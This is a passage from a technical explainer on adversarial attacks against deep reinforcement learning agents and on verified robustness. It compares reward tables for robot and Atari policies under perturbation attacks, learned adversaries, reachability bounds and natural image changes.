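| Robot | Agent | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3,523 | 3,080 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,415 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO (convex) | 3,704 | 3,709 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
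| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO (convex) | 4,487 | 4,475 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |

On Walker2d, ordinary PPO loses at most 3% of its reward under the first three attacks but 80% under RS, so someone who ran only the first three would conclude that it is already robust. On Hopper, SA-PPO with convex relaxations loses 7% under MAD and 67% under RS+MAD.

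MAD is weak here because the largest change in the action may not be the most harmful one. The alternating attack on the corridor robot has the same flaw. Every sensor error changes the robot's action by 0.1 metres, the maximum for any allowed error, but every error after the first pushes the robot back across the centre. The strongest adversary changes the action by the same amount, but always in the harmful direction. SA-PPO also trains the agent to limit the quantity that MAD maximises, so MAD tests the agent against the kind of change it was trained to resist.

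Training runs in reinforcement learning vary a lot, so a single agent could be robust by luck. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of PPO agent at least 15 times and attacked all of them. The median SA-PPO agent consistently did better than the median PPO agent under the strongest attack. The improvement is therefore real, even though SA-PPO's reward under that attack is far below its reward under the MAD attack.

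### Model-based and learned adversaries

All five attacks choose each perturbation separately, without planning ahead. In 2020 Tsui-Wei Weng, Sven Gowal and others published an attack that plans with a learned model of the robot's dynamics.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried a version of this attack on their RADIAL-PPO agents. The attack trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, it simulates the next three steps without perturbation, then uses gradient ascent to adjust the current observation so that the simulated robot ends up as far as possible from where it would have been.

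The attack was about as strong as MAD. At ε = 0.075 it reduced the average reward to 4,350 on Walker2d, 4,383 on HalfCheetah and 3,439 on Hopper, compared with 4,475, 4,480 and 3,252 for MAD. Oikarinen and colleagues found this encouraging but called the test preliminary. Their attack tries to divert the robot rather than make it fall, and they had not tuned the dynamics model.

Later attacks train the adversary by reinforcement learning, with the agent's loss as its reward. SA-RL (Huan Zhang and others, 2021) trains a network to output the perturbation directly. PA-AD (Yanchao Sun and others, 2022) trains a network to output only the direction in which to push the agent's behaviour, and a single gradient step then finds a suitable perturbation. PA-AD's network therefore has far fewer values to output when the observation has many more coordinates than the action.

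In 2025, Li and colleagues compared these adversaries with earlier attacks. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median agent. The radius is 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for Ant. CAR-PPO is the version trained with PGD.

| Robot | Agent | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,081 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,518 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |
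| Hopper | CAR-PPO | 3,711 | 3,473 | 1,652 | 2,430 | 2,640 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,622 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| Walker2d | CAR-PPO | 4,755 | 4,637 | 4,379 | 4,307 | 4,303 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
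| Ant | CAR-PPO | 5,029 | 4,549 | 3,553 | 3,099 | 3,911 |

PA-AD was the strongest of the four attacks against seven of these ten agents, SA-RL against two and RS against one, so no single attack is enough to measure robustness. On Walker2d, SA-PPO scored 3,356 points against SA-RL but only 997 against PA-AD.

A perfectly trained adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack. On Hopper, however, CAR-PPO scored at least 2,430 points against both learned adversaries and only 1,652 against RS, so the learned adversaries fell short of the worst case by at least 778 points. Training an adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem and can fail for the same reasons as training any other policy.

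No attack tested on CAR-PPO in Walker2d takes away more than a tenth of its reward. This is an impressive result, but it gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, since a stronger attack could lower it further. SA-PPO also looked much stronger on this robot in 2020 than it does now, because the best attack available then left its agents with more than 2,000 points.

### Verified and attacked returns in small control tasks

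Wendl and colleagues use tasks small enough to bound the worst-case return from both sides. The agent's reward is the negative of a weighted distance from a target state, as in the corridor example. Attacks give an upper bound on the worst-case return, and reachability analysis gives a lower bound, the verified return. The analysis assumes that the agent is always at the point of the enclosing set farthest from the target, which adds half the set's width to the distance between its centre and the target.

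The comparison includes agents trained against a naive random search, a gradient attack and MAD. Agents trained against the naive and gradient attacks did better under those attacks than agents with ordinary training, but their verified returns were no better. Agents from set-based training had higher verified returns as the radius grew, although the more cautious version did worse than ordinary agents at small radii.

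Wendl and colleagues conclude that training on attacks improves robustness only against the attack used. Their results fit this conclusion but do not prove it, because a low verified return can mean that some other attack would succeed or that the enclosing sets are too large. For the attack-trained agents, the true worst-case return lies between the verified return, a lower limit that did not improve, and the return measured under attack, an upper limit that did.

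Another of their tests isolates the effect of loose bounds by running four verification tools on the same navigation agents. The table shows how many seconds each tool needed for a proof.

| Agent | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 423 | 130 | no proof | no proof |
| Set-based training | 2.0 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 1,903 |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the ordinary agent safe, so JuliaReach and NNV failed to do so because of limitations in the tools, not because the agent was unsafe. Set-based training let all four tools prove the agent safe, including those that do not use the zonotopes on which it was trained.

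These tasks have simple, known dynamics. For Hopper, Wendl and colleagues could report only rewards under random noise and MAD, because current tools do not support the dynamics of MuJoCo robots. Therefore, no robot in the two tables of attack results has a verified lower limit.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

A perfect verifier and a perfect attack would give the same result, but that result would cover only the perturbation set. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on changes that mostly fall outside this set: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, sideways shifts, changes of perspective and compression artefacts. These changes require no access to the agent's network, and the same change applies to every frame.

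Korkmaz compared ordinary double DQN agents with agents trained by SA-DQN and RADIAL, with ten runs for each result. The measure was the impact,

(score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − lowest possible score),

which is 0 if the change does nothing and 1 if the agent collapses completely.

Many of the changes were slight. In BankHeist, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction. Korkmaz also used LPIPS to measure how different the images look. LPIPS is a distance between the internal activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network, and it tracks human judgements fairly well. In Pong, a small change of perspective had a distance of 0.014 and an impact of 0.996 on the ordinary agent. A standard adversarial attack developed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had almost the same impact at a distance of 0.613.

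The impacts on the three kinds of agent were as follows.

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
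| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robust training failed to protect the agents against most of these changes. But we cannot tell from the table which agents are more robust, because nearly all of them collapse. Korkmaz used the same strengths as in the attacks on ordinary agents and did not adjust them for the robustly trained ones. The only large difference is in BankHeist, where blur hardly affects SA-DQN.

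The evidence that ordinary agents are more robust comes from varying the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel almost completely destroyed the robustly trained agent's performance but barely affected the ordinary agent's. Ordinary agents also did better under changes in contrast, rotation and compression across a wide range of strengths.

Korkmaz offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine, rapidly varying patterns, while changes in brightness and contrast affect the coarse structure. Training that protects against fine patterns might make an agent depend more on coarse ones. The measured spectra support this account of how the images change, but they do not show which patterns the networks rely on.

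Defenders of certified training can reply that the certificates never covered these changes. SA-DQN and RADIAL policies were trained and certified for changes of up to 1/255, or one grey level, per pixel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the smallest brightness change in Korkmaz's range is about three times as large. In BankHeist, the combined change in brightness and contrast multiplied each pixel by 1.2 and added 40, which moves a black pixel by 40 grey levels and a mid-grey pixel by about 66. Shifts and rotations can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a bright one.

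This reply is correct, and none of Korkmaz's results contradicts a certificate. But they are evidence against the broader hope that robustness in a small box will carry over to other disturbances. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that the field's terms can sound very convincing to people who do not know how little the guarantees cover.

Some of Korkmaz's brightness changes fit inside the larger perturbation sets used for attacks. Adding four grey levels to every pixel is allowed at a radius of 5/255, where ten-step PGD did not lower RADIAL-DQN's score in Pong and lowered it by 12% in BankHeist. If the same agents collapse under that shift, a uniform change in brightness does more damage than the perturbations PGD found. This is only a hint, because the studies may differ in their agents and image processing, but it is consistent with the low scores that Wu and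 Vorobeychik obtained with stronger attacks.

A verifier can cover changes in brightness and contrast if the specification includes them. For a fixed frame x, the changed frame αx + β is an affine function of α and β. One can therefore put an affine layer in front of the network, followed by ReLUs that keep the pixels between black and white, and verify the combined network over a range of α and β. The verifier then has two inputs to split instead of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame.

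Such a certificate can extend well beyond the radius of a box. In the two-action example at (1, 0), adding β to both inputs changes the margin of action A to 0.5 + 2β as long as both ReLUs stay active, so the action is safe for every β above −0.25, however large. A box certificate is limited to a radius of 0.25, because a larger box also contains observations in which s₁ falls and s₂ does not.
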